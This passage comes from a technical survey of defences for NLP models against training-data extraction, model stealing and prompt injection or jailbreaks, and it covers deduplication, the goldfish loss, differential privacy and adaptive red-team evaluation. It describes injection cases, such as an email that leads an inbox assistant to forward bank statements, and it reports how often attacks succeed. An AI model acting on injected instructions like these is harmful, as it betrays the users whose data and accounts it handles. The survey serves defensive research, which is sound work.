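# Defences against training-data extraction, model stealing and test-time manipulation in NLP systems

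## The three attacks and how a defence against them is tested

Natural language processing (NLP) covers programs that handle human language, such as spam filters, translation systems and chat assistants. Most of these programs now use a language model trained on a very large body of text. Attackers can harm the owner or users of such a system in three ways: by extracting passages of the text it was trained on (training-data extraction), by collecting its answers to copy the model (model stealing), or by feeding it text that makes it misbehave (test-time manipulation). Researchers have proposed many defences against each, but many of these failed when someone seriously tried to break them.

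### What a language model is and who can reach it

A language model processes text as tokens, which may be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "Dear Sir or", a model of English puts nearly all the probability on "Madam". To write a reply, the system picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it and repeats the calculation. Some services return the logarithms of the probabilities (log-probabilities) along with the text.

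A model's weights are the numbers inside it that determine these probabilities. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model gives more probability to the token that came next in the training text. According to Wallace's lecture slides, *Security and Privacy in NLP*, developers usually gather a massive general collection of text, prepare a smaller set for fine-tuning (further training towards a particular task or manner of answering), train the model, deploy it widely and then update it from users' interactions. Text from either training set can leak from the finished model. Attackers can also plant bad examples in the training data, which is called data poisoning and has its own literature.

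An attacker's options depend heavily on their access to the model. Many companies keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send text through an API (application programming interface), which returns only answers. Others publish the weights for anyone to download. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of access. A white-box attacker has the weights and can see the model's internal states and compute gradients, which show how a small change to the input would affect the output. A black-box attacker with scores can only send inputs, but gets the model's numerical scores back. The weakest attacker sees only the generated text. A developer who publishes weights permanently gives everyone white-box access and can no longer limit or filter what people do with their copies.

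### The attacks and what they harm

Training-data extraction harms the confidentiality of the data a model was trained on. *Data Privacy and Security*, a set of MIT course notes, gives the example of a company that trains a code-writing model on private repositories, some of which contain keys to live services. Someone who queries the model may get it to print one of those keys. Extraction is possible because models memorise, meaning they can reproduce some training passages word for word or nearly so. Developers do not want to remove this ability altogether. Wallace compares a president's birthday, which users want exactly right, with a private person's social security number. A model may store both in the same way.

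Membership inference is a more limited attack, in which the attacker already holds a record and wants to know only whether it was in the training set. This can still do harm. If a hospital trained a model solely on patients with HIV, learning that a person's record was in the training set reveals their diagnosis.

A measure called perplexity connects the two attacks. For a passage of n tokens x₁ … xₙ,

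perplexity = exp( −(1/n) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) ),

where p is the probability that the model gave each token in view of the ones before it. If the model gave every token a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2; if it was certain of every token, it is 1. Training pushes perplexity down on the training text, so an unusually low value hints that the model has met the passage before. (It is only a hint, since stock phrases also score low.) In the extraction attack that the MIT notes describe, the attacker has the model generate a great deal of text and then uses membership inference to pick out the passages that are probably memorised. A refined version recovered hundreds of memorised examples from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model.

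Much of a model-stealing attack looks like ordinary use. For example, a rival sends a hosted assistant many programming questions, saves the answers and trains its own model on them. Training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, is called distillation. Companies routinely do this with their own models, but it counts as stealing when the teacher's owner has not agreed. Other attacks recover part of the weights from the API's answers. Both kinds of attack breach the confidentiality of a model that its owner may have spent a great deal of money to train. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, point out that a stolen copy also helps an attacker recover training data and prepare misleading inputs, because the attacker can study the copy for as long as they like.

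A thief can also steal a model without querying it, by breaking into a server and copying the file of weights. Companies guard against this with ordinary computer security, such as access controls, encryption and monitoring of staff and machines. Changing the model's answers does not help. People who analyse attacks through a model's outputs usually assume that the attacker cannot break in. For a hospital that publishes a model trained on patient records, for example, the MIT notes assume that the attacker can take the model apart but cannot get the patients' data by compromising the hospital's servers.

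Test-time manipulation harms the integrity of the system's behaviour and takes several forms. In an adversarial example, an attacker changes an input slightly so that the model gives the wrong answer, as when a spammer swaps a few words and the filter lets the message through. In a jailbreak, a user gets a chat assistant to produce something its developer forbids. In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in text that the model processes for somebody else. For example, an assistant summarising its user's inbox might read an email that tells it to forward the user's bank statements, and do so. Nasr and colleagues distinguish the last two by whether the attacker defeats the intentions of the designer, as in a jailbreak, or those of the user, as in a prompt injection.

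Terminology varies. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), by Zou and colleagues at the security firm Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, calls attacks typed straight into the chat "direct" prompt injections and those hidden in outside data "indirect" ones. In the public competition that Zou and colleagues ran, indirect attacks succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for direct ones.

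Injection matters most for agents, systems in which a model acts through tools such as email, a browser or a payment service. Anthropic notes in the system card (safety report) for its model Claude Opus 4.5 that one poisoned web page can compromise any agent that processes it, so the attacker doesn't need to choose a victim. An injection can also breach confidentiality, as with the bank statements, but it leaks the user's current data rather than the training set.

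### What a defence can aim at

A defence may aim to prevent the attack, as when a developer removes duplicated passages from the training text so that the model memorises fewer of them. It may instead let the attack run but make its product less useful, for instance by altering a model's answers so that a student model trained on them learns badly. A third aim is detection and attribution. An operator may notice an account whose queries look like systematic copying, or add a provenance signal to the outputs, a statistical mark that should show up later in any model trained on them. Finally, a defence can limit the damage. If the email assistant has to ask its user before it sends anything outside the company, an injection may achieve little even if it completely controls the model.

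A defence should be judged by its aim. If a rival trains a good student model on marked answers, that defeats a defence meant to keep copies from performing well, but it defeats a mark meant to establish the copying afterwards only if the mark has also disappeared from the student.

### Assuming that the attacker knows the design

A claim of security needs a goal and a description of what the attacker can and cannot do, called a threat model. The MIT notes give an example for a service that labels pictures. The provider wants nobody to extract its model. It assumes that an attacker may send any valid image and may know the model's architecture, but cannot see the internal activations, cannot make more than 1,000 queries an hour, and will not spend more than $100,000 on computation, because beyond that point the model is not worth stealing. The service is secure only if no attacker within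 those limits can extract the model. The query limit applies per hour, with no cap on the total, so an attacker can make 24,000 queries every day. The same approach works for text systems, although defences against copying need extra assumptions about what the copier does with the answers before training on them.

A threat model should assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even when the enemy knows its design, and security engineers still follow this rule. Engineers publish designs, employees take their knowledge to new jobs, and a patient attacker can infer a good deal from a system's responses. Replacing a leaked design may also require retraining the model, whereas a company can change a leaked password within minutes.

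An adaptive attacker uses that knowledge to build the attack around the defence. In an adaptive test, the evaluators act as this attacker. They study the defence, propose inputs that might get past it, score how close each one came, and use the most promising to propose better ones. Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published language-model defences this way and fully or substantially broke all of them. They describe four ways to run the loop: with gradients, with reinforcement learning (in which a second model earns rewards for successful attacks), with automated search, and with people. A defence that fails against any of them is not robust. If every attempt fails, the evaluators have learned only that they could not break the defence with the effort they spent, and a more skilled attacker might still break it.

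Researchers learned this first on adversarial examples, mainly with images. Nasr and colleagues cite Athalye and colleagues (2018) and Tramèr and colleagues (2020) among the works showing that variants of simple, well-known attacks repeatedly broke defences published at leading conferences. Those attacks could be automated with an optimisation procedure that needed little compute. Automated attacks on language models are slow and need a lot of compute, and skilled people still routinely do better, so a convincing test now needs people as well as programs.

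Many evaluations rely on a fixed list of old attacks. Such a list overstates protection because people wrote the attacks against earlier systems and nobody adapted them to the defence being tested. The developer may also have trained the model on the same list or a similar one. *GPT-Red* (2026), OpenAI's report on an automated attacker, puts the company's latest models at the ceiling of commonly used robustness evaluations. That may reflect real progress, but a test that every new model passes cannot show how much is left to do, and OpenAI built a stronger attacker instead.

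Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) covers an experiment that measured the difference. Researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH trained small models to resist injections. Off-the-shelf attacks succeeded in less than 0.5% of attempts on AgentDojo, a public set of everyday agent tasks. Attackers who rewrote their injections over about 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of a set of 40 tasks. Some of that gap comes from the choice of tasks, because the researchers had picked 40 on which the unprotected model was vulnerable.

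The same researchers found that training on more attacks does not necessarily produce a better defence. They retrained one copy of a model on 7,132 successful attacks from one tool and another copy on 4,282 from a second tool. Under the worst of three unfamiliar attacks, the first copy failed on 19 of the 40 tasks and the second on 11. The tests are small, but the copy trained on more attacks did worse in three of four set-ups. The researchers suspect that much of the longer list repeated a few tricks in new wording.

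A defence that stops casual abuse is worth having even if experts can beat it, because most real attackers are not experts with a cluster of processors. Nasr and colleagues deliberately set aside how much effort an attack takes and ask whether a defence can be beaten at all. They argue that one which falls to 24 hours on commodity hardware offers no security of the kind cryptographers mean. Which standard is right seems to depend on whether attacks can be reused. Making attacks harder protects people if each victim requires fresh work, but if one expert can find an attack and post it for thousands to copy, casual attackers can use it without doing that work themselves.

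### What to measure

The attack success rate is the share of attacks, or of attacked cases, in which the attacker reaches the goal. The rate depends heavily on which of these is counted. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes a month-long competition with about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or 3.4%. Zou and colleagues report an average success rate of 12.7% over user sessions. Counted by scenario, the rate is 100%, because every model broke its rules at least once in each of the 44 scenarios.

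The number of test cases matters too. Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on computer-use tasks against an adaptive attacker with 200 attempts. The attacker succeeded in 85.7% of cases without extra safeguards and 92.9% with them. These percentages match 12/14 and 13/14, which suggests that the test had only about 14 scenarios and that the apparent harm from the safeguards reflects a difference of one scenario.

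For the other two kinds of attack, evaluators have to decide what counts as success. In extraction it might be the number of training passages recovered, and in model stealing it might be how closely the copy matches the original on a set of tasks.

Defences also have drawbacks for legitimate users. The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs or users that a defence wrongly flags. Because attacks are rare, even a low rate can produce more false alarms than the operator can handle. If 100 out of a million requests are attacks, a detector that catches 90 of them and flags 1% of the harmless requests raises about 10,000 false alarms, or about 111 for every attack it catches.

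Utility is how useful the defended system remains, which the attack success rate doesn't measure. In one comparison from the experiment that Help Net Security covered, a detector called PromptGuard blocked slightly more injections than the researchers' own method. But it discarded every document it flagged, including information the agent needed, and the agent finished only 16.19% of its users' tasks under attack.

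The remaining measure is how much an attack requires in queries, money or skilled time. Nasr and colleagues mention a well-known automated method that takes 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 queries each) to produce one 20-token string. A strict query limit would obstruct that method but do little against a person who needs a dozen tries.

### One attempt and a hundred

Few attackers stop after one failure, so a success rate means little without the number of attempts. Results for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, are dated but illustrate this. Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, transcribed the company's chart of "prompt-injection style attacks". They succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63.0% within 100. The tests were hard, since Gray Swan had selected attacks that worked on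 several models, and The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* relays a description of them as "very strong".

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With p = 0.047, this gives 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100. The reported figures are lower, and much lower at 100 attempts.

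Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain how such a gap arises. They examined repeated jailbreak attempts on 159 harmful prompts and found that the formula holds well for individual prompts but fails for the average, because the prompts vary enormously in difficulty. Attacks on the easy prompts succeed within the first few attempts, and after that the average rises only as attacks on the hard ones succeed. With enough very hard prompts, the negative logarithm of the average success rate after k attempts shrinks roughly in proportion to k⁻ᵇ for some constant b, far more slowly than it does for any single prompt. One model, Llama 3 8B, had no such hard prompts, so its average rose faster.

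Two kinds of test case are enough for this. In a hypothetical example, attempts succeed 9% of the time on half of the test cases and 0.3% of the time on the other half.

| Attempts | Reported for Claude Opus 4.5 | All cases equally hard | Half at 9%, half at 0.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.65% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 32% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% | 63% |

This mixture of easy and hard cases roughly matches the reported figures, although other mixtures would too. With 100 attempts, an attacker would almost certainly break an easy case and would have about a one in four chance of breaking a hard one. The 4.7% average fits neither kind of case, and a company building on the model cannot tell from it which half its own application resembles.

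Differences in difficulty may not be the whole explanation. A hundred attacks from one collection probably share a few tricks, so when one fails, similar ones tend to fail too, which would also slow the rise in success rate over repeated attempts. An adaptive attacker has the opposite effect by learning from each failure. In Anthropic's adaptive test on coding tasks, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 with extended reasoning succeeded 0.3% of the time on a single attempt and 10.0% of the time within 200 attempts. Independent attempts on equally hard cases would have given about 45% within 200. So even with an adaptive attacker, the hard cases seem to dominate. Willison concluded that developers should design applications assuming that a motivated attacker will find a way to trick the model.

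Newer models do better, but on different tests. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports July 2026 results from a benchmark called IPI. Attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts, compared with 3.1% and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. Gray Swan later launched a public tracker. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the share compromised within 15 attacks ranged from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for an open-weight model from Nvidia. Comparing these numbers with the 4.7% of 2025 doesn't measure progress, because the attacks, the tasks and the number of attempts all changed.

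## Reducing memorisation through the data and the training loss

A model cannot leak a passage it never memorised, so developers can first guard against training-data extraction before and during training. They can remove repeated passages or personal details from the data, or change the loss, which is the quantity that training minimises. These measures shape the weights, so they still work after a developer publishes the weights.

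### Why models memorise some passages and not others

In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested memorisation by giving a model the start of a training passage and always taking its most probable next token. They counted the passage as extractable if the output exactly matched the passage's next 50 tokens. They ran the test on GPT-Neo, a family of open models with 125 million to 6 billion weights, trained on The Pile, a public 825 GB text collection.

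On a sample weighted towards repeated passages, each tenfold increase in model size added about 19 percentage points to the share of passages that could be extracted. That share also rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of copies in the training text. The largest model completed 33% of the passages after a 50-token prompt and 65% after a 450-token prompt. An evaluator who uses short prompts will therefore underestimate how much a model has memorised, although an attacker who doesn't already have much of the text is also limited to short prompts.

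To check how much of this could be good guessing, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which was trained on different text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, mostly number sequences and stock phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%. The rates were far lower on passages drawn at random. They estimated that the 6-billion-parameter model had memorised at least 1% of The Pile.

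Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, found that when the attacker supplied no prompt, models generated a passage that appeared ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that appeared once. Doubling the number of passes through the training set roughly tripled the rate for all passages.

These figures describe small models from 2022 and earlier. Few developers of current commercial models disclose their training text, so outsiders can seldom repeat the measurements, but they can test whether a model reproduces well-known books. *Memorization* (2025) reports that Meta's Llama 3 70B reproduced the most text among the models compared, especially from older, popular books, which presumably have many copies online. Llama 3.1 70B, a later model of the same size, generally reproduced less. Size alone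 therefore does not determine how much a model reproduces, and the developer's choices about data and training may matter a good deal.

### Deduplication

Web collections contain a lot of repeated text. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) found a 61-word passage about wedding designs that appears 61,036 times in C4, a collection of 360 million web documents. C4's makers had already removed repeated paragraphs. Comparing every pair of documents would take about 65 million billion comparisons, so Lee and colleagues built two faster methods of finding duplicates.

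One method for removing exact duplicates joins all the documents into one long string and sorts every position in it alphabetically by the text that begins there. For the word "banana", the sorted list is "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na", "nana", and the repeated "ana" begins two neighbouring entries, "ana" and "anana". Two copies of a paragraph likewise end up side by side, however far apart they were in the collection. A single pass over the list finds every repeat, and the program cuts any shared run of 50 or more tokens from one of the copies.

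The other method looks for documents that are nearly the same, such as two airline pages that differ only in the names of the cities. It treats each document as a set of five-word runs and estimates the Jaccard index, the number of runs the two documents share divided by the number of different runs in both together. To avoid computing this for every pair, the program reduces each document to a short signature and compares signatures. A pair with Jaccard index s becomes a candidate with probability

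1 − (1 − s²⁰)⁴⁵⁰,

which is over 99% at s = 0.8, about 30% at 0.7 and under 2% at 0.6. The program then checks each candidate pair word by word and, if they are similar enough, removes one document entirely.

Lee and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion weights on the original C4 and on each cleaned version, then had each model generate 100,000 texts without a prompt. After one pass over the original data, 1.9% of the tokens a model generated were in runs of at least 50 tokens copied from the training set. That fell to 0.14% with exact deduplication and 0.19% with near-duplicate removal. The models trained on cleaned data predicted new text as well as the original model, and sometimes better, with less training data. Kandpal and colleagues drew a million samples from two of the same models and found 1,427,212 distinct 400-character training passages from the original model and 68,090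 from the one with exact deduplication, about 21 times fewer.

Deduplication reduced membership inference less than it reduced the reproduction of training passages. Kandpal and colleagues scored membership inference by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the attack ranks a random training passage above a random new one, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. After deduplication, the AUC of one attack fell from 0.76 to 0.67, but that of an attack that compares the model's perplexity with a second model's fell only from 0.88 to 0.87. The deduplicated model rarely reproduces a training passage, but when it does, an attacker can still often identify the passage as training data.

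Deduplication also helped least with the passages that had the most copies in the original data. Among passages with fewer than 35 copies in the original C4, Carlini and colleagues could extract 3.6% from the ordinary model and 1.2% from the one trained with exact deduplication. They found no benefit for passages with more than roughly 100 copies, and suspect that the matching missed slightly different versions of these passages.

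### Copies that escape the matching

Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, measured how much altered copies of a sequence contribute to its memorisation. They wanted to help authors prove that a developer had used their work, by planting in it unusual sequences that survive deduplication. For each of 100 sequences of 100 tokens, they inserted ten versions into a book. They then fine-tuned a model with 1.3 billion weights on the books and tried to distinguish the planted sequences from new ones.

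| What the book contained | Membership inference AUC |
|---|---|
| Ten identical copies | 0.90 |
| Ten versions, 4 tokens replaced | 0.87 |
| Ten versions, 32 tokens replaced | 0.68 |
| One copy | 0.59 |

Near-copies with four replaced tokens contributed almost as much to each other's memorisation as exact copies did. If near-copies contributed nothing, the middle rows would look like the last. These figures show that the model recognises the sequences, but not that it can reproduce them.

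Neither of the standard methods catches these versions reliably. If each quarter of a 100-token sequence has one replacement, the longest unchanged run is at most 48 tokens, which is under the 50-token threshold. Document matching does not help when the sequence appears in two otherwise different books, and it can fail even on short documents. Four scattered changes in a 100-word text alter 20 of its 96 five-word runs, which gives a Jaccard index of 76/116, or 0.66. By the formula above, the program would consider that pair only about 9% of the time.

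Shilov and colleagues found that near-duplicates occur naturally in training data. Almost 30% of the duplicated sequences they examined in The Pile had at least one other version that differed by no more than four replaced tokens. A developer who removes only exact copies may therefore believe that a passage occurs once when the model has in effect been trained on it several times.

### Removing personal data

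Leaking a phone number can do harm even if the number appears only once in the training data. Lee and colleagues point out that deduplication does not remove bank passwords or medical records, which should never be in the training data. Developers therefore search the text for personal details and replace them with placeholders, a process called scrubbing.

The simplest tools look for fixed patterns. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on a family of open Swiss models with 8 and 70 billion weights, describes a filter that finds email addresses, IP addresses and international bank account numbers and replaces each with a neutral marker. Pattern matching needs little enough computation to run over hundreds of terabytes, but it cannot find a name or a diagnosis. The Apertus developers also left code and mathematical text unscrubbed, because the patterns matched too many harmless strings there.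 Developers accidentally leave passwords and access keys in code, but these three patterns would not have matched them.

Developers find names with a tagger, a smaller model trained on hand-labelled text to mark each word as part of a person's name, a place, a date or none of these. A program then masks the marked words, so that "Maria Keller saw Dr Osei in Basel" becomes "PERSON saw Dr PERSON in PLACE". Taggers miss misspelt names, nicknames and names unlike those in their training text. If a tagger catches 97% of mentions and its errors are independent, a name that occurs 20 times has a 46% chance of being missed at least once. Masking also doesn't hide a person whom the rest of the sentence identifies, such as the only dentist in a named village. Developers can mask more aggressively, but the language model then learns less about public figures, court cases and geography.

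In *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, Lukas and colleagues (2023) studied GPT-2 models fine-tuned on legal, medical and email text. They concluded that scrubbing reduces the leakage of personally identifiable information but does not prevent it.

Attacking a trained model to find which records leak, then removing those records and retraining, can leave other records exposed. In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2022) removed the examples most vulnerable to membership inference from the training data of image classifiers. After retraining, other examples that had been safe became vulnerable to the same attack. Exposure seems to depend partly on how unusual an example is compared with the rest of the data, so when the most unusual examples are removed, others become the most unusual.

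*Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information in Language Model Training* (Borkar et al., 2025) reports a similar effect for personal data in language models. Removing some people's details could lead a model to memorise other people's, and adding details could also increase memorisation of those already present. A company that deletes one person's data on request and retrains its model may therefore expose someone else's, so it has to test the retrained model again.

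### The goldfish loss

Ordinary training minimises the average of −log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) over every token of the training text. Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs*, proposed leaving some tokens out of that average:

loss = −(1/|G|) · Σ Gᵢ · log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁).

Here Gᵢ is 0 for a skipped token and 1 for any other, and |G| is the number of tokens that are not skipped. The model still receives the skipped tokens as context for later ones, but it is not trained to produce them. If it later begins to reproduce the passage, it has to predict each skipped token from what it has learned about the language in general, and a wrong prediction usually makes the rest of the output diverge from the passage.

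The program has to skip the same tokens each time a passage recurs. If it skipped a new random quarter of the tokens in every copy, the chance of skipping a given token in all of ten copies would be about one in a million, so the model would eventually train on the whole passage. Hans and colleagues instead feed the 13 preceding tokens into a hash function, which turns them into a number between 0 and 1 that looks random but is always the same for the same tokens. If the number is below 1/k, the program skips the next token. Two websites that carry the same article thus get the same gaps, apart from the first few tokens after any difference. With a much shorter window, the program would also skip the same words in common phrases every time. At seven tokens, for instance, a model might never learn to finish "the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power".

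If a model has a 99.9% chance of producing each token it trained on, as in a toy calculation by Hans and colleagues, then under the ordinary loss it recites a 100-token passage with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. A loss that skips one token in every k leaves out about 25 of them when k = 4. If the model guesses each skipped token correctly with probability q, its chance of reciting the passage falls to 0.999⁷⁵ · q²⁵. When k = 50, the loss skips only about two tokens.

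| Chance of guessing each skipped token | Ordinary loss | One in 4 skipped | One in 50 skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 26% | 82% |
| 80% | 90% | 0.35% | 58% |
| 50% | 90% | about 3 in 100 million | 23% |

The goldfish loss protects long, unpredictable text well but protects text that anyone could guess poorly. It is also weak for short secrets, because the skipped tokens may all fall outside them. If a phone number takes up four tokens, skipping one token in 50 leaves all four in the loss 92% of the time. The goldfish loss therefore cannot replace scrubbing.

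Hans and colleagues tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter model, which they trained for 100 passes over 100 Wikipedia articles. The model memorised 84 of the articles word for word with the ordinary loss and none with k = 4. In a more realistic test, they mixed 50 copies each of 2,000 articles into 20 billion tokens of web text. With k = 3 or 4, the model's recall of the articles was mostly similar to that of a model that had never seen them.

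Skipping tokens slows learning. With k = 4, a model needs 26.7 billion tokens of text to get as much training as 20 billion provide under the ordinary loss, which takes a third more computation. Given that extra text, it predicted new text about as well as a model trained with the ordinary loss. With k = 50, the extra computation is only about 2%.

Attackers can work around the gaps. Hans and colleagues tried beam search, in which the attacker pursues 30 possible continuations at once and keeps the most probable. The attacker must control how the model picks its tokens and already have the start of the passage. The defence held at k = 3, but the search recovered more as the gaps became rarer. An attacker who knows the hash function could do better by working out where the gaps are and guessing only there. The defence also didn't prevent membership inference. At a false positive rate of 0.1%,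 one attack identified more than 60% of the training articles at every setting tested. Hans and colleagues acknowledge that the method offers no guarantee of the kind that differential privacy gives.

The paper that introduced the goldfish loss left open whether it would work on much larger models. *Democratizing AI* (2025) applied it with k = 2 while further training models with 70 and 405 billion weights, and exact recall fell to about the level for text left out of that training. Recall rose slightly in the larger model, probably because it had already memorised some of the Wikipedia pages in its original training, which the goldfish loss cannot undo.

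Apertus is the largest test so far of using the goldfish loss from the start of training, with 15 trillion tokens and k = 50. Its developers planted passages from old books between 1 and 128 times, then prompted the models with up to 5,000 tokens of each. They measured recall by Rouge-L, the share of the original that reappears in the right order, with gaps allowed. The 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.178 on passages absent from its training data and 0.188 on those planted 128 times. The developers did not train a matching model on the ordinary loss, so part of the result might come from spreading 128 copies over so much text. But smaller experiments suggest that the loss matters. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) reports that an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the ordinary loss scored above 0.95 on most passages after 128 exposures, while goldfish models stayed below 0.4 with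 comparable benchmark results.

The failures in *Apertus* again came from near-duplicates. Of 10,672 planted passages, the models reproduced 22 almost fully, all from works such as the Bible, Shakespeare's plays and the US Constitution, which also appear all over the web. Apertus used a 50-token window for the hash, and the planted passages had a line break about every 21 tokens. The program therefore skipped different tokens in web copies with different line breaks, and the model could learn from one copy the tokens skipped in another. Hans and colleagues had advised developers to standardise spacing and similar details before hashing. That would help with line breaks, but a single changed word would still alter the hash for the next 50 tokens.

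## Differential privacy in training

Deduplication, scrubbing and the goldfish loss reduce what known attacks recover, but they do not limit what a better attack might recover. Differential privacy does, because it is a mathematical condition on the training procedure that guarantees no single record in the training data has much influence on the finished model.

### The definition

Training involves chance, for instance in which examples the program draws at each step, so two runs on the same data give different models. Let M be the training procedure, D a dataset, and D′ a dataset that differs from D in one record. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

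Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

for every such pair of datasets and every set S of possible outcomes. S might be the set of all models that complete a certain customer's name with her home address. The inequality then compares the chance of getting such a model when her record is in the data with the chance when it is not.

The privacy budget, ε (epsilon), limits the ratio between the chances of a training outcome with and without a given record. If ε and δ (delta) were both 0, the two chances would have to be equal, so no record could influence the model and it would learn nothing. A larger ε gives a looser limit. δ is an allowance for outcomes that exceed the limit. It has to be tiny, because a procedure that published each record in full with probability δ would satisfy the definition. Developers usually try to keep δ below one divided by the number of records.

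With ε = 2, e^ε is about 7.4. Suppose one training record contains a customer's six-digit code, and a model trained without this record would produce the code by luck one time in a million. With the record in the data, the chance is at most 7.4 in a million, plus δ. If an attacker gets 1,000 different guesses out of the model, the chance that one is correct is one in 1,000 without the record and at most 7.4 in 1,000, plus δ, with it. The same bound applies to membership inference. If an attack wrongly flags an absent record 0.1% of the time, it can correctly flag that record at most 0.74% of the time, plus δ, when it is present.

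### What the guarantee covers

The inequality holds for every set of outcomes, and an attack can only compute something from the finished model, so the limit applies to every attack. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) calls any later use of privately trained weights "post-processing", which cannot weaken the guarantee. The guarantee holds even if the attacker has the weights, knows every other record in the dataset and the whole training procedure apart from its random numbers, and spends years adapting the attack. The MIT notes therefore present differential privacy as a way out of the cycle in which researchers propose defences and attackers break them.

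The proof applies only if the developer implements the procedure correctly. According to *JAX-Privacy* (2026), which describes Google's software library for private training, the procedure's components have to fit together closely. Existing training libraries keep them apart, which makes a correct implementation hard to build and check.

Even when implemented correctly, differential privacy leaves much unprotected. If a model learns from thousands of medical records that doctors prescribe a certain drug almost only for HIV, anyone who knows that Maria Keller takes the drug can infer her diagnosis. This does not breach the guarantee, since the model would have learned the same thing without her record. The guarantee also covers only data processed by the private training procedure, not, for example, text that users later paste into the finished system.

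### Training with clipped and noisy gradients

Most developers who want differential privacy use DP-SGD, which Abadi, Chu and colleagues adapted from ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016). In SGD, the program repeatedly draws a batch of training examples and computes their average gradient, a list with one number per weight that shows how to change the weights to lower the loss. It then moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

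DP-SGD first computes a separate gradient gᵢ for each example. It then clips any gradient whose length exceeds a fixed bound C:

clipped gᵢ = gᵢ / max(1, ‖gᵢ‖ / C),

where ‖gᵢ‖ is the gradient's length. With C = 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to length 1, and one of length 0.5 stays as it is. Next, the program adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise and divides by the batch size L:

update = (1/L) · (Σ clipped gᵢ + noise).

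It draws the noise for each weight from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with standard deviation σC, where σ is the noise multiplier.

The noise must be large enough to hide the presence of any possible example. Without clipping, one unusual example could change the sum by any amount. *Scaling up Differentially Private Deep Learning with Fast Per-Example Gradient Clipping* (2020) points out that noise large enough to hide such an example would make the computation useless. After clipping, no example can change the sum by more than C, so noise proportional to C is enough.

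Each training step reuses the data and consumes some of the privacy budget. A component called the accountant tracks the total privacy loss. Adding up the losses from every step would overestimate this total, so Abadi and colleagues devised a tighter calculation, the moments accountant, in which the total grows roughly in proportion to q√T, where q is the fraction of the data in each batch and T is the number of steps. Quadrupling the number of steps therefore roughly doubles the privacy loss. The calculation assumes that each batch is drawn at random, so that an attacker cannot know which steps used a given example.

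Large batches help because the program adds the noise once per batch and then divides it by the batch size. Google's VaultGemma, a privately trained model with 1 billion weights, used a noise multiplier of 0.614 and batches of about 518,000 text sequences. For a model with d weights, the noise in an averaged update has a length of about σC√d / L, or 0.04C for VaultGemma. The averaged gradient can be at most C long. With the same noise multiplier and a batch of 1,000, the noise would be about 19C long, far larger than the gradient in any single update. However, larger batches use each example more often, which uses up the privacy budget faster unless the developer also has more data or adds more noise.

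Most of the extra computation goes into the large batches. VaultGemma's 100,000 batches contain about 53 trillion tokens in total, or roughly four passes over a dataset of 13 trillion. Private training must also clip each example's gradient separately, whereas ordinary training needs only the average. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025) works out how computation, privacy and accuracy trade off. Google's announcement of the model, *VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025), gives the main practical result as training a much smaller model, with much larger batches, than would be sensible without privacy. It adds that loosening ε brings diminishing returns unless the developer also has more computation or data.

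Clipping and noise both reduce accuracy. Clipping shrinks the largest gradients, which tend to come from unusual examples, and noise obscures information that only a few examples contain. Both effects are intended, since private details usually appear in only a few examples. But many harmless facts are equally rare, and the procedure has no way to distinguish them from private details.

### Repeated secrets and the unit of privacy

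The definition compares datasets that differ in one record, and the developer chooses what counts as a record, known as the unit of privacy. If a secret appears in k units, removing it means removing all k, so the inequality has to be applied k times. The factor e^ε becomes e^(kε), and δ is multiplied by (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1). If ε = 2 and an output would have a probability of one in a million without any of these units, the limits on its probability with them (leaving out δ) are as follows.

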